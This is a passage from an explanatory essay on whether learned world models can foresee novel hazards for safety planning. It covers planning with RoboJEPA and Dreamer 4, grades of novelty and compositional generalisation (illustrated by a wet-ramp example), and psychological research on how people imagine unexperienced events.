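# Can learned world models imagine genuinely novel situations for safety planning?

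## How does an agent plan with a learned world model?

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent in it. A robot arm with a world model can compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. This appeals to people who work on safety because an agent that learns only from its own experience must cause an accident before it can learn to avoid one, and some accidents allow no second attempt. With a good enough world model, the agent could reject the dangerous movement beforehand. It is hard to know whether this still works when the danger resembles nothing in the training data. Much depends on how the agent combines prediction, scoring and the choice of action.

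Control engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1960s, but they mostly wrote the equations by hand (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). Learned models came to prominence in 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network. DeepMind's MuZero later reached superhuman play in several games without access to their rules, by predicting only the quantities its planner needed. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from these systems to today's large models trained on video.

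### The parts of a world model

Two parts are essential. The encoder turns an observation $o_t$, such as the camera images at time $t$, into a latent state $z_t$, a compressed internal description of the scene. The dynamics model takes that latent state and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent state:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

The agent can feed the prediction back into the model with another action to get $z_{t+2} = f(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$, and repeat this for any number of steps. This chain of predictions is called a rollout. Researchers often call the process "imagination", though mechanically it is one function applied repeatedly.

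The formulas simplify a little. A single image does not show how fast a ball is rolling or what has just disappeared behind a box. Practical systems therefore either update the latent state from its previous value or give the model a window of recent observations (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*).

For example, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta's research lab FAIR and its academic partners, presents a family of world models for robots, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The encoder, reused from an earlier video model, divides a 240-by-320-pixel image into 300 patches and describes each patch with 1,664 numbers. This is more numbers than the image itself contains, so the image is "compressed" in content, not in size, because the encoder's training favoured features that help predict missing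 parts of a video over exact pixel values. The team trained the dynamics model on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Training penalised errors in predicting the next latent state, as well as errors that arose when the model continued from its own predictions for several steps. The multi-step training was included because a model that has only ever started from true states predicts poorly when its input contains its own small errors.

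RoboJEPA returns a single predicted future for each sequence of actions. Other dynamics models return a probability distribution, from which a program can draw many futures. The difference matters for rare outcomes, because if a glass tips over in one push out of twenty, a single best prediction will normally show the glass standing.

Many systems add a component that scores predicted states by estimating either a reward (higher is better) or a cost (lower is better). Some also have a decoder, which turns latent states back into images.

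### One cycle of planning

The planner is the procedure that compares rollouts of candidate actions and chooses among them. The commonest scheme for robots is model-predictive control: plan a short way ahead, carry out the beginning of the plan, look again and make a new plan. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future?*, write the general problem as a search for the action sequence with the highest expected total reward over a planning horizon of $\tau$ steps:

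$$\max_{a_{t:t+\tau}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+\tau} r(s_{t'}, a_{t'})\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state and $r$ is the reward. In RoboJEPA, the goal is a photograph of the finished task, such as a cup held above the table. The encoder converts this photograph once into a target $z_g$. A cycle on a real Franka robot arm then runs as follows.

1. The encoder converts the current camera images into a latent state.
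2. The planner samples 4,096 sequences of five actions. Each action moves the gripper a short way in three dimensions and opens or closes it.
3. The dynamics model rolls out every sequence, five steps deep.
4. The planner scores each rollout by the distance $\lVert \hat{z}_{t+5} - z_g \rVert_1$, the sum of absolute differences between the last predicted latent state and the target.
5. It keeps the 20 best sequences, computes their average and spread, and samples a new batch around them. This refinement, known as the cross-entropy method, runs for 15 rounds on the first plan and 10 on later ones.
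6. The arm executes the first two actions of the final average. The cameras take new images, and the cycle restarts with the unused remainder of the old plan as its first guess.

The first plan takes about 300,000 single-step predictions, which a cluster of graphics processors completes in several seconds. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), RoboJEPA's predecessor, executed only one action before planning again. Agents replan often because errors build up along a rollout, and a new observation removes them. Programs for board games usually search a branching tree of moves instead of sampling whole sequences.

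The results are respectable for a robot given one goal image and no practice on the task. Using the 8-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials, with 30 attempts at each task.

The cost function in step 4 contains no term for danger. Damage affects a plan's score only if it makes the final predicted view, from one side camera, look different from the goal photograph. If the arm would brush a person's hand on the way and the hand would be out of the picture by step five, the contact would not worsen the score. A designer can add a penalty for such contact, since the general formula allows any reward at every step, but someone then has to specify or learn what counts as harmful. The search can also settle on a plan that scores well only because the model predicts its outcome wrongly.

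The horizon also limits planning. A model of this type learns to predict a certain number of steps ahead, and *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that such models rank the correct actions no better than chance when the goal is beyond that range. Zholus and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated kitchen, where the arm had to reach around a coffee machine. When they trained on rollouts of only two steps, bigger models often did worse than smaller ones. When they extended the training rollouts to ten steps, performance rose predictably with computing power, although models below 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the machine. A short horizon can also hide danger. Harm that would happen at step six doesn't affect a comparison of five-step rollouts, and by the time replanning brings it into range, the arm may have too little room to avoid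 it.

### Predicting pixels or predicting latent states

RoboJEPA can plan without generating images, while other world models generate the future as video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that planning in V-JEPA 2's latent space takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes for planning with generated pixels under comparable conditions.

Latent predictions are harder for people to inspect than predicted video, because nobody can spot a hazard such as a knife by looking at half a million numbers. Zholus and colleagues trained a decoder solely to visualise the rollouts. It has to fill in three frames between each pair of predicted ones, so some of the motion in the video comes from the decoder rather than the world model. An engineer who checks the video for hazards therefore sees something slightly different from what the planner scored.

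Latent models and video models are less distinct than their names suggest. Most video generators also compute with compressed codes internally, but their developers train those codes so that a decoder can restore the image. The practical difference is whether training forces the latent state to retain everything visible, though either kind of model can miss a hazard. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds with the same planner in *AnyGoal*, and they warn that a video model can have low average error and still miss a small change that decides the task. A latent model may never encode a shard of glass, and because the shard covers very few pixels, getting it wrong adds almost nothing to a pixel model's training error.

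### Three uses of a world model

RoboJEPA's planner uses its world model to choose actions at the moment of decision. A world model can also supply the experience from which a policy learns, where a policy is a learned rule that maps observations directly to actions, with no search. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the newest, Dreamer 4, which is trained in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict recorded video. Next, the system learns to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards. Finally, the policy trains inside rollouts that each start from a recorded moment. The policy picks the actions, the dynamics model predicts what follows, and the predicted rewards determine how the policy changes. Another component estimates the reward still to come after the rollout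 ends, which partly makes up for a short horizon.

Dreamer 4 was tested in the video game Minecraft, where an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. The previous version, DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds after extensive practice in the game itself. Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without any contact with the game. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes, making it the first agent to do so from recordings alone. Hafner and colleagues chose this restriction with robots in mind, because letting a partly trained robot learn by acting is often unsafe.

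The third use of a learned world model is to test a separate system. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team adapted Veo, a commercial video generator, to produce what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each commanded movement. The team then connected existing robot policies to this simulator. It ranked eight versions of the policy in much the same order as more than 1,600 real trials did, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team also used it to look for unsafe behaviour. In simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to close the laptop. When the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

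These uses differ in when prediction happens. A planner runs its world model while the agent acts, so it at least has a chance to respond to a danger that first appears then. A policy trained in rollouts normally acts without generating new ones, so it relies on foresight it acquired from situations that came up in training. When the world model is used as a simulator, engineers, rather than the agent, use the test results to anticipate dangers.

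### Four jobs in foreseeing a hazard

"Foreseeing a hazard" covers four separate tasks: proposing a situation, predicting what follows, judging whether it is dangerous, and acting on that judgement. The three systems divide these tasks quite differently.

| Job | RoboJEPA, planning | Dreamer 4, training a policy | Veo, testing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the situation | The cameras supply it; the planner varies only the arm's movements | Recorded play supplies the starting points; the policy varies the actions | Researchers and other AI models write requests and edit images of scenes |
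| Predict what follows | One future per sequence, five steps deep | Sampled rollouts | Eight seconds of video |
| Judge it | Distance to the goal image | Learned reward and value estimates | Human viewers |
| Act on the judgement | The arm carries out the best-scoring plan | Training changes the policy | Engineers decide; the tested policy stays as it was |

A system can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. The scissors hazard was found because somebody put scissors into the scene. Veo's developers did not use the world model to come up with such hazards. They generated requests with matching images and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to discard any that lacked a hazard or an ambiguity. Given the scene, Veo correctly predicted what the policy would do, but the policy did not account for the fact that closing the lid would break the screen. Prediction can also fail. In one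 of the team's videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. The difficulty of prediction depends heavily on whether the situation rearranges familiar things or contains something absent from the training data.

A lower average prediction error identifies the better world model for planning, but it gives little help in telling whether the particular plan a robot is about to carry out will fail. Zholus and colleagues compared whole models and found that prediction error tracks planning success closely enough to substitute for tests on a real robot. Maes and colleagues instead compared individual runs of the same model. They had two world models plan hundreds of runs of a simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and the prediction errors on successful and failed runs largely overlapped.

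## What makes a situation genuinely new to a model?

A robot's world model almost never receives a camera image that exactly matches one in its training data, but most of the differences are harmless. To identify the ones that matter, it helps to describe a situation by its factors, the properties that can vary, and then check which values and combinations of values the training data contain.

Suppose a delivery robot has driven on dry flat floors, dry 10° ramps and wet flat floors, and has never slid. New situations for this robot fall into four levels of novelty.

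| Grade of novelty | What the training data lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Only this particular case | A dry 10° ramp in another building |
| Novel combination | Familiar values occurring together | A wet 10° ramp |
| Unseen value | This value of a familiar factor | A dry 35° ramp |
| New factor or law | Any variation in the factor, or any case governed by the law | The rolling deck of a ferry |

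An unseen value or a new factor requires extrapolation. A novel combination contains only familiar values, but handling it is harder than it sounds. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction, calling a prediction problem "out-of-support" when it includes situations with zero probability in the training data. "Out-of-combination" is the special case in which every factor's value has appeared in training, but perhaps never in that combination.

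The training data's support has no sharp edge in practice. A slope of 10.03° may not appear in any log, but nobody would call it new. Researchers therefore estimate how densely the data fill each region and choose a cutoff. Nam and colleagues, whose AnyGoal benchmark tests world models on novel combinations, count a situation as unfamiliar if it lies in a sparser region than 99% of the training examples. A situation inside the support can also be so rare that the model had only two examples to learn from.

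### The gap between familiar parts and familiar wholes

The AnyGoal paper has a compact notation for this. Call the factors $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and the action $a$. The joint training support, $\mathcal{C}^{\mathrm{tr}}$, is the set of complete combinations of factors and action that occur in the training data. $\mathcal{Z}_k^{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of values that factor $k$ takes anywhere in those data, and $\mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of actions. Pairing every familiar value with every other gives a larger set:

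$$\mathcal{C}^{\times} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{Z}_k^{\mathrm{tr}}\right) \times \mathcal{A}^{\mathrm{tr}}$$

The combinatorial gap, $\mathcal{C}^{\times} \setminus \mathcal{C}^{\mathrm{tr}}$, contains every combination of familiar parts that never occurred in training. Ignoring actions, the robot's $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$ has four members, since slope and wetness each take two values. Its logs contain three of them, and the wet ramp is missing. The notation omits any factor that never varied in the logs. If every floor in them stood still, floor motion is not a factor, and the ferry deck lies outside $\mathcal{C}^{\times}$.

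The gap between seeing every value and seeing every combination grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten well-chosen situations can show every value of ten factors with ten values each, but those factors have $10^{10}$ combinations. A fleet that recorded a new combination every second would need about 317 years to record them all. Real logs cover the combinations more slowly, because they mostly come from agents pursuing a goal. If a driver always brakes before corners, even thousands of hours of logs won't show what happens when the driver doesn't brake.

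High accuracy on $\mathcal{C}^{\mathrm{tr}}$ does not settle what a model will predict in the gap. Training penalises errors only on combinations that occurred, so two models can agree on all of them and disagree everywhere else. Nam and colleagues give an extreme case. Suppose the recorded driver always takes the action $\pi(z)$ in state $z$, and let $T^{\star}$ be the true dynamics. Now take a model that ignores the action it receives:

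$$\hat{T}(z, a) = T^{\star}(z, \pi(z))$$

The model makes no errors on the recordings, but it gives a planner the same forecast for every action, so it is useless for choosing between them. Testing it on held-out recordings of the same driver would not expose the fault.

An ordinary network can fail badly on new combinations of features it has already seen. In a small experiment in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to draw pictures of two simple shapes from a list of their positions, sizes, forms and colours. During training, one shape always kept its standard appearance while the other varied. The network scored an $R^2$ of 0.95 on pictures of this kind, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average picture. Across all combinations of the two shapes, it scored −0.50. A second model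 drew each shape separately and then applied a known rule for overlaying them. It scored 0.95 on all combinations after training on the same pictures, so those pictures were sufficient for a model with the right structure.

### The wet ramp

A wheeled robot slides when the tangent of the slope's angle exceeds the coefficient of friction between its wheels and the floor. Suppose that coefficient is 0.6 on a dry floor and 0.15 on a wet one. The tangent of 10° is 0.176, so on a 10° slope the robot would slide only if the floor were wet.

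| Situation | Tangent of slope | Friction | Margin (friction − tangent) | Slides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry flat floor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.600 | No |
| Dry ramp | 0.176 | 0.6 | 0.424 | No |
| Wet flat floor | 0 | 0.15 | 0.150 | No |
| Wet ramp (never seen) | 0.176 | 0.15 | −0.026 | Yes |

One kind of model estimates how much each factor contributes to sliding and adds the contributions. Neither the ramp nor the water has produced sliding on its own, so the model predicts none for the wet ramp.

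Some quite flexible models are bound to reason this way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which are simplified stand-ins for neural networks, in the case where the similarity of two situations depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can fit any training data with two components, because its output has the form

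$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

and the last term can store a separate correction for every pair. For a pair that never occurred there is no stored correction, so the output is just $f_1 + f_2$. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory also captured the behaviour of several standard image networks on similar tasks.

A model that has learned friction and slope as separate causes predicts the slide because the ramp's slope, 0.176, exceeds the wet friction coefficient, 0.15. It is less obvious how the model could have learned these causes, since its logs contain no example of the robot sliding. It would have to infer friction from other evidence, perhaps a little extra wheel spin on wet floors, and it might learn the rule for when things slide from parcels slipping off a tilted tray. The friction estimate also has to be accurate, because a model that put wet friction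 at 0.18 would wrongly predict that the ramp is safe.

If the robot had logged its margin in the same situations, however, a purely additive model would have correctly predicted the slide. The slope lowers the margin by 0.176 and the water lowers it by 0.45, so the predicted margin is 0.6 − 0.176 − 0.45 = −0.026, and a negative margin means the robot slides. The margin shrinks while the robot is still safe, whereas a record of slides stays at zero until the accident. Engineers who want a model to foresee accidents therefore have a good reason to log how close the system came to one.

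### What a prediction outside the data rests on

Pharmacologists face a similar problem when they know how patients respond to each of two drugs but not to both together. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) proves that single-drug data can determine the response to the combination under several assumptions, including that the drugs interact through a weighted total of their doses and that random variation between patients shifts that total before the body responds to it. The variation in response among patients on one drug then shows how the response continues at totals that the dose alone never reaches. Bumps that briefly steepen a ramp could give the robot similar information.

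Without such assumptions, the answer depends on how the factors are connected. In *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyse two properties that have each appeared without the other, as with the wet ramp. They use the example of a peacock eating ice cream. If the two properties depend on separate features of the scene, the data determine the full distribution of scenes that have both. If the properties share a feature, such as the beak in this example, the data generally don't determine that distribution, although one can often still construct a possible scene. A world model might likewise produce a believable video of the wet ramp but have no sound basis for the probability of a slide.

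*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for guaranteed success on novel combinations, with a computer-checked proof. The model's chain of computation must match the real structure of the task, and each internal representation must hold enough information without redundancy. Whether a model meets the first requirement depends on the task's real structure, which recordings from $\mathcal{C}^{\mathrm{tr}}$ usually can't identify because they are compatible with more than one structure.

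The size of the gap matters less if each effect has few causes. Nam and colleagues point out that a whole situation can be new while every mechanism in it receives familiar inputs. If sliding depends on two of the ten factors, a model that has learned this needs to cover only 100 combinations of those two, whatever the values of the other eight. This would let the robot cope with a dry ramp at night with an unfamiliar parcel. It does not help with the wet ramp, because sliding depends on both slope and wetness, and the data lack that combination.

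For unseen values, Netanyahu and colleagues found a way to turn some extrapolation into recombination. Suppose the robot has driven on many slopes up to 10°. It has never met a 15° slope, but it has met an 8° slope, and it has met pairs of slopes that differ by 7°. The method predicts the new case from the known starting point $x'$ and the known difference $\Delta$, and it works when the true answer is a sum of a few products, each multiplying a function of $\Delta$ by a function of $x'$. Gravity's pull along a ramp fits, since it is proportional to the sine of the slope and

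$$\sin(x' + \Delta) = \sin x' \cos\Delta + \cos x' \sin\Delta$$

The reach is limited. A known slope plus a known difference gets no further than 20°, so the 35° ramp stays out of range.

According to *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), the training distribution does not specify any outcome outside its support, so any prediction there requires an assumption. The paper derives upper and lower bounds by assuming that the unknown function is no more extreme outside the data than inside them. This assumption is sensible for many statistical purposes, but it would rule out sliding if nothing ever slid in the training log.

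Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, argues that prediction is sometimes possible even when a new situation involves a factor that never varied in the data. Ord calls this "hyperpolation". For example, the curve $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$ looks arbitrary on its own, but it is a straight slice through the circular ripple $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, taken 20 units from the centre. The ripple is simpler than the curve, which is a reason to believe in it. Infinitely many other surfaces contain the same curve, so the inference depends on a preference for simplicity. Similarly, a model that had somehow arrived at Newton's laws could work out how a rolling deck affects a robot, whereas one that had only fitted curves to slope and wetness could not.

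### Is every prediction extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that every new image counts as extrapolation under a standard geometric definition. If they are right, the four grades lose much of their point. The definition treats each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

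In many dimensions, almost every new point falls at least slightly outside the convex hull of the training examples, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. For points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, the number of examples needed to keep new ones inside the hull is about $2^{d/2}/d$, which is 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. The same happens inside neural networks. Balestriero and colleagues tested random selections of the 512 internal features of a network trained on ImageNet photographs. With ten features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with 30 features, 1% did.

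Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that those features occupy a space with far fewer dimensions. He compressed the activity of small image classifiers to between four and eight dimensions, which was enough to preserve their accuracy, and found most test images inside the hull.

The geometry is correct, but it shows only that the hull is a poor guide to difficulty. Networks classify ordinary test images well even though nearly all of those images lie outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. This does not mean that networks predict well everywhere. The hull also gives odd results for the robot. On a graph of slope against wetness, the three familiar situations form a triangle. A half-wet 5° ramp lies on its edge and so counts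 as interpolation, though the robot has met neither a half-wet surface nor a 5° slope.

Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull does. But measuring closeness would not have protected the robot, because the wet ramp differs by only one factor from each of two safe situations, the dry ramp and the wet flat floor.

### New to whom?

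The wet ramp is new to this fleet's logs, but a web-scale collection of videos will include plenty of cars sliding down wet hills, and the hazard is certainly familiar to people. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and the same distinction applies to hazards. A planning agent relies on what its own model has learned, so a hazard that people know well can still be new to the agent.

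Training on web video should therefore turn many novel combinations into new instances. However, a clip of a skidding car rarely records the friction or the driver's inputs, so it may not show how a particular robot's wheels would behave. Nobody can list the combinations in millions of hours of video either, so it is hard to establish whether a given hazard is inside the support of the training data. Events new to all human records are a separate problem, and their frequency matters to anyone who has to certify a system.

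Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches a space defined by accepted rules and may find ideas nobody has had before. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring at a time when chemists thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms. Among the grades of novelty, novel combinations resemble combinational creativity, and Ord links hyperpolation to transformational creativity. The correspondence is loose because Boden classifies ways of thinking, while the grades classify situations.

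A system that only recombines its training data can still imagine something genuinely new, at least where safety is concerned. Each part of the wet ramp is familiar and harmless, and neither causes the slide alone. Whether a situation counts as a recombination also depends on which parts and joining rules are chosen. Netanyahu and colleagues made a 15° slope into a recombination by describing it differently, and every possible image is a recombination at the level of pixels. Boden concedes that there is no sharp border between exploring a set of rules and transforming it, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was impossible before. Recombination is not enough, however, when a system's parts are fixed and inadequate. If nothing in the model's latent state can represent a moving floor, no rearrangement of that state will produce the ferry.

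Boden considered combinational creativity the hardest of the three kinds for AI. Computers could always generate combinations, but selecting the valuable ones required world knowledge that no system had in 2009. Although today's large models encode far more knowledge, finding hazards poses the same selection problem. A short program can list all ten billion combinations of ten factors, but picking out a hazardous one, such as the wet ramp, still requires a way to judge them.

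## How do people imagine events they have never experienced?

People often foresee trouble in situations they have never been in. A driver who has driven only on dry hills and wet flat roads can usually picture a car sliding down a wet hill. Psychologists call this episodic simulation, which means imagining a specific event that one has not experienced. It seems to depend heavily on episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. Semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as the fact that water makes roads slippery, also matters.

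Early evidence of the link between memory and imagination came from people with amnesia. In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving asked a patient known as K.C., who had lost his memory of past experiences, what he might do the next day. K.C. could not answer and described his state of mind as "blank", as Donna Rose Addis and Daniel Schacter recount in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Another patient, H.M., developed amnesia after surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. When he was asked the same question in 1992, he replied "whatever is beneficial" (Mullally and Maguire, 2014, *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*).

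In 2007, Schacter and Addis proposed the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, which holds that people imagine new events using the same process they use to remember past ones. Under this hypothesis, people remember an event by retrieving details, such as a face, a room or an object, and piecing them together again, rather than by replaying a finished recording. When they imagine a new event, they take details from several past events and combine them for the first time.

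On this view, people can misremember for the same reason that they can imagine. Memory lets details move freely between events, so a detail sometimes ends up in the wrong one. Pendleton and Clayton (2026), in *Time in mind*, go further and argue that memory's main adaptive function is to supply material for simulating the future, since natural selection favors survival rather than accurate record-keeping. This claim about why memory evolved is much harder to test than the claim about how imagination works.

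### Remembering and imagining in the scanner

If remembering and imagining rely on one process, they should engage the same parts of the brain. Addis, Wong and Schacter (2007) tested this in *Remembering the past and imagining the future* with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Participants saw a noun for 20 seconds and had to think of an event from a set period, such as the past week or the next year. They pressed a button once they had an event in mind, then spent the remaining time filling in details.

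The left hippocampus, part of a structure deep in the temporal lobes, was active when people first constructed either a past or a future event. Constructing future events also engaged the right hippocampus and a region at the very front of the brain. When people then added details, brain activity was very similar in the two tasks. The shared regions make up the core network, which includes the hippocampus and areas along the middle of the frontal and parietal lobes. Much of this network is also active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do and their minds wander.

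This overlap is weaker evidence than it first appears. Someone who sees the word "table" and is asked to imagine a future event might remember spilling coffee on the kitchen table last week and move the accident to next week. Researchers call this recasting. The brain activity would then match because the person was remembering in both cases. The comparison also had a second problem. All the past events were remembered and all the future events were imagined, so any extra activity for future events could come from thinking about the future or from making something up.

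### Events built from shuffled memories

Addis, Pan and colleagues (2009), in *Constructive episodic simulation of the future and the past*, designed an experiment to deal with both problems. They analysed data from 18 young adults, who had each listed 170 events from the previous five years and named a person, a place and an object from each event. The researchers then shuffled these details, so a participant in the scanner might see a friend from one memory, a kitchen from another and a coat from a third. Participants had 24 seconds to imagine a single new event containing all three details.

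Participants imagined events that could happen in the next five years and events that could have happened in the last five years but had not. They also recalled real events and, as a control task, arranged three objects by size in a sentence. Each of the four tasks had 20 trials.

People found it surprisingly easy to imagine future events. They failed to produce a specific event on only about 3% of the imagining and remembering trials. On average, they took 7.5 seconds to bring an imagined future event to mind and 7.1 seconds to recall a real one. They rated the imagined events almost as detailed as the memories (3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1).

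The core network was active even though the shuffling had ruled out recasting a whole memory. Within it, one set of regions, including the front of the hippocampus, responded more to imagining than to remembering. Another set, including areas that process vision, responded more to remembering. *The Future of Memory* (Schacter, Addis and colleagues, 2012) describes the patterns of activity for imagined past and future events as nearly identical. Much of the activity that had seemed specific to foresight therefore seems to come from constructing events, whether past or future.

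The brain may still handle imagining the future differently from imagining a scene with no date. The same review describes patients with Parkinson's disease who had difficulty imagining future events but not undated scenes. In their encyclopedia article, Addis and Schacter note that recent work treats the sense of time and the retrieval and recombination of details as separate components. Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll (2024), in *Eliminating episodic memory?*, ask whether episodic memory is still a natural category if one system produces both memories and imagined events.

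In world-model terms, the shuffled events are novel combinations of familiar people, places and objects. Participants did not have to imagine an unseen value or a new factor. There are signs that imagination becomes poorer further from experience. Schacter and colleagues report, for example, that people imagine future events more vividly and in more detail when the setting is familiar.

The researchers also proposed the combinations, which is one of the harder parts of foreseeing a hazard, and participants had only to fill them in. Being able to recombine details on request does not mean that people normally do so unprompted. Clayton McClure, Elwell and colleagues (2024), in *On second thoughts*, contrast three explanations for spontaneous thoughts about the future: people may construct them on the spot, recast them from memories, or recall them from earlier occasions when they imagined the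 same thing. The scanner experiments did not measure accuracy either, so a participant could score highly for an event that would never have unfolded as imagined.

If joining the details for the first time is the demanding step, imagining the same event again should require less hippocampal activity. Van Mulukom, Schacter and colleagues tested this in *Re-Imagining the Future* (2013) by having 20 people imagine 60 events made from shuffled details, three times each. Activity in the right hippocampus fell steadily from the first time to the third, and it was reliably linked to activity in the rest of the network only the first time. Activity did not decline this way during the control task, which again involved comparing the sizes of objects.

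Meanwhile, average ratings for the detail of the imagined events rose from 1.4 to 2.3 on a 0-to-3 scale, and the time needed to bring an event to mind fell from 4.4 to 2.6 seconds. Hippocampal activity therefore does not simply reflect how much detail a person is picturing, which fits the idea that it reflects assembling the event. But an event is also most novel the first time someone imagines it, and the hippocampus responds to novelty. Van Mulukom and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate these two explanations, or rule out that the brain was storing the new event in memory.

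### When the scene falls apart

Brain scans show which regions are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. Studying patients with damage to those regions tests this more directly. *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2007) compared five people who had amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with ten healthy people of similar age, education and IQ.

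Each participant described ten imaginary situations. Seven were ordinary scenes, such as lying on a tropical beach or visiting a museum, and three were personal events that might really happen, such as something at the weekend. The researchers asked participants to invent something new and not to describe a memory. They scored the descriptions for content and quality, and participants rated their own experience. Afterwards, participants picked statements that fitted what they had imagined, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". The researchers used these choices to calculate an index of how spatially coherent the scene was.

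| Average score | Patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness (0 to 60) | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| References to where things were | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| People, animals and objects mentioned | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Spatial coherence | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Own rating of vividness (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Own rating of "being there" (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients could still name things that belonged in a scene, but they had trouble arranging them into a single place. One patient, quoted by Mullally and Maguire, said, "There is no scene in front of me here." Hassabis and colleagues also gave one of the five patients relevant pictures, sounds and smells, and his descriptions did not improve. This suggests that he had the parts of a scene but could not combine them, though the test involved only one person.

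The patients' ratings of vividness and presence did not differ significantly from those of the healthy group, even though their descriptions were much poorer. They did report fragmentation when they chose from the list of more specific statements. Vividness ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether the scene was coherent.

These findings led to a rival account, scene construction theory. Eleanor Maguire, one of its originators, and Sinéad Mullally argue that the hippocampus mainly contributes by building spatially coherent scenes, in which both memories and imagined events are set. As evidence, they point out that patients with hippocampal damage can vividly imagine single objects. The theory also explains why these patients have great difficulty navigating, and Mullally and Maguire say the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis does not explain this. The evidence about single objects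 is less decisive, because picturing one object involves less assembly of any kind.

Not all patients with hippocampal damage have this difficulty. One of the five in the 2007 experiment, known as P01, imagined scenes as well as healthy people did. He had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but a later scan showed activity in what remained on the right side while he was imagining scenes. In 2010 Larry Squire and colleagues reported a group of patients with hippocampal damage who imagined future events normally. Mullally and Maguire respond that those patients were not amnesic, because their memory was only mildly worse than the control group's and the difference was not statistically significant.

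Surviving tissue is a plausible explanation for P01, because the scan gives independent evidence of it. But applying that explanation to every patient who succeeds makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any of them might have enough hippocampus left. *Imagining the future*, a brain-imaging study of how people construct novel events, suggests instead that the results conflict because imagination consists of several processes, and partial damage may impair some and spare others. The patient groups are also tiny, so one unusual person can change the results. However, Maguire's own group later found the same fragmented scenes in seven new patients, and other teams have reported similar difficulties.

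The two accounts have since become more similar. Addis and Schacter's encyclopedia article lists scene construction alongside storing, retrieving and recombining details as processes that the hippocampus supports. In both accounts, imagining an event requires the right details and something that relates them to each other.

### Why fragments are not enough

Mullally and Maguire describe another group who can imagine scenes despite amnesia, people whose hippocampal damage occurred early in life. Imagining scenes seems to take them effort, and they may be relying on what they know about the world instead of visualising anything. A person who knows what beaches are like can work out that there should be sand, waves and perhaps a few umbrellas.

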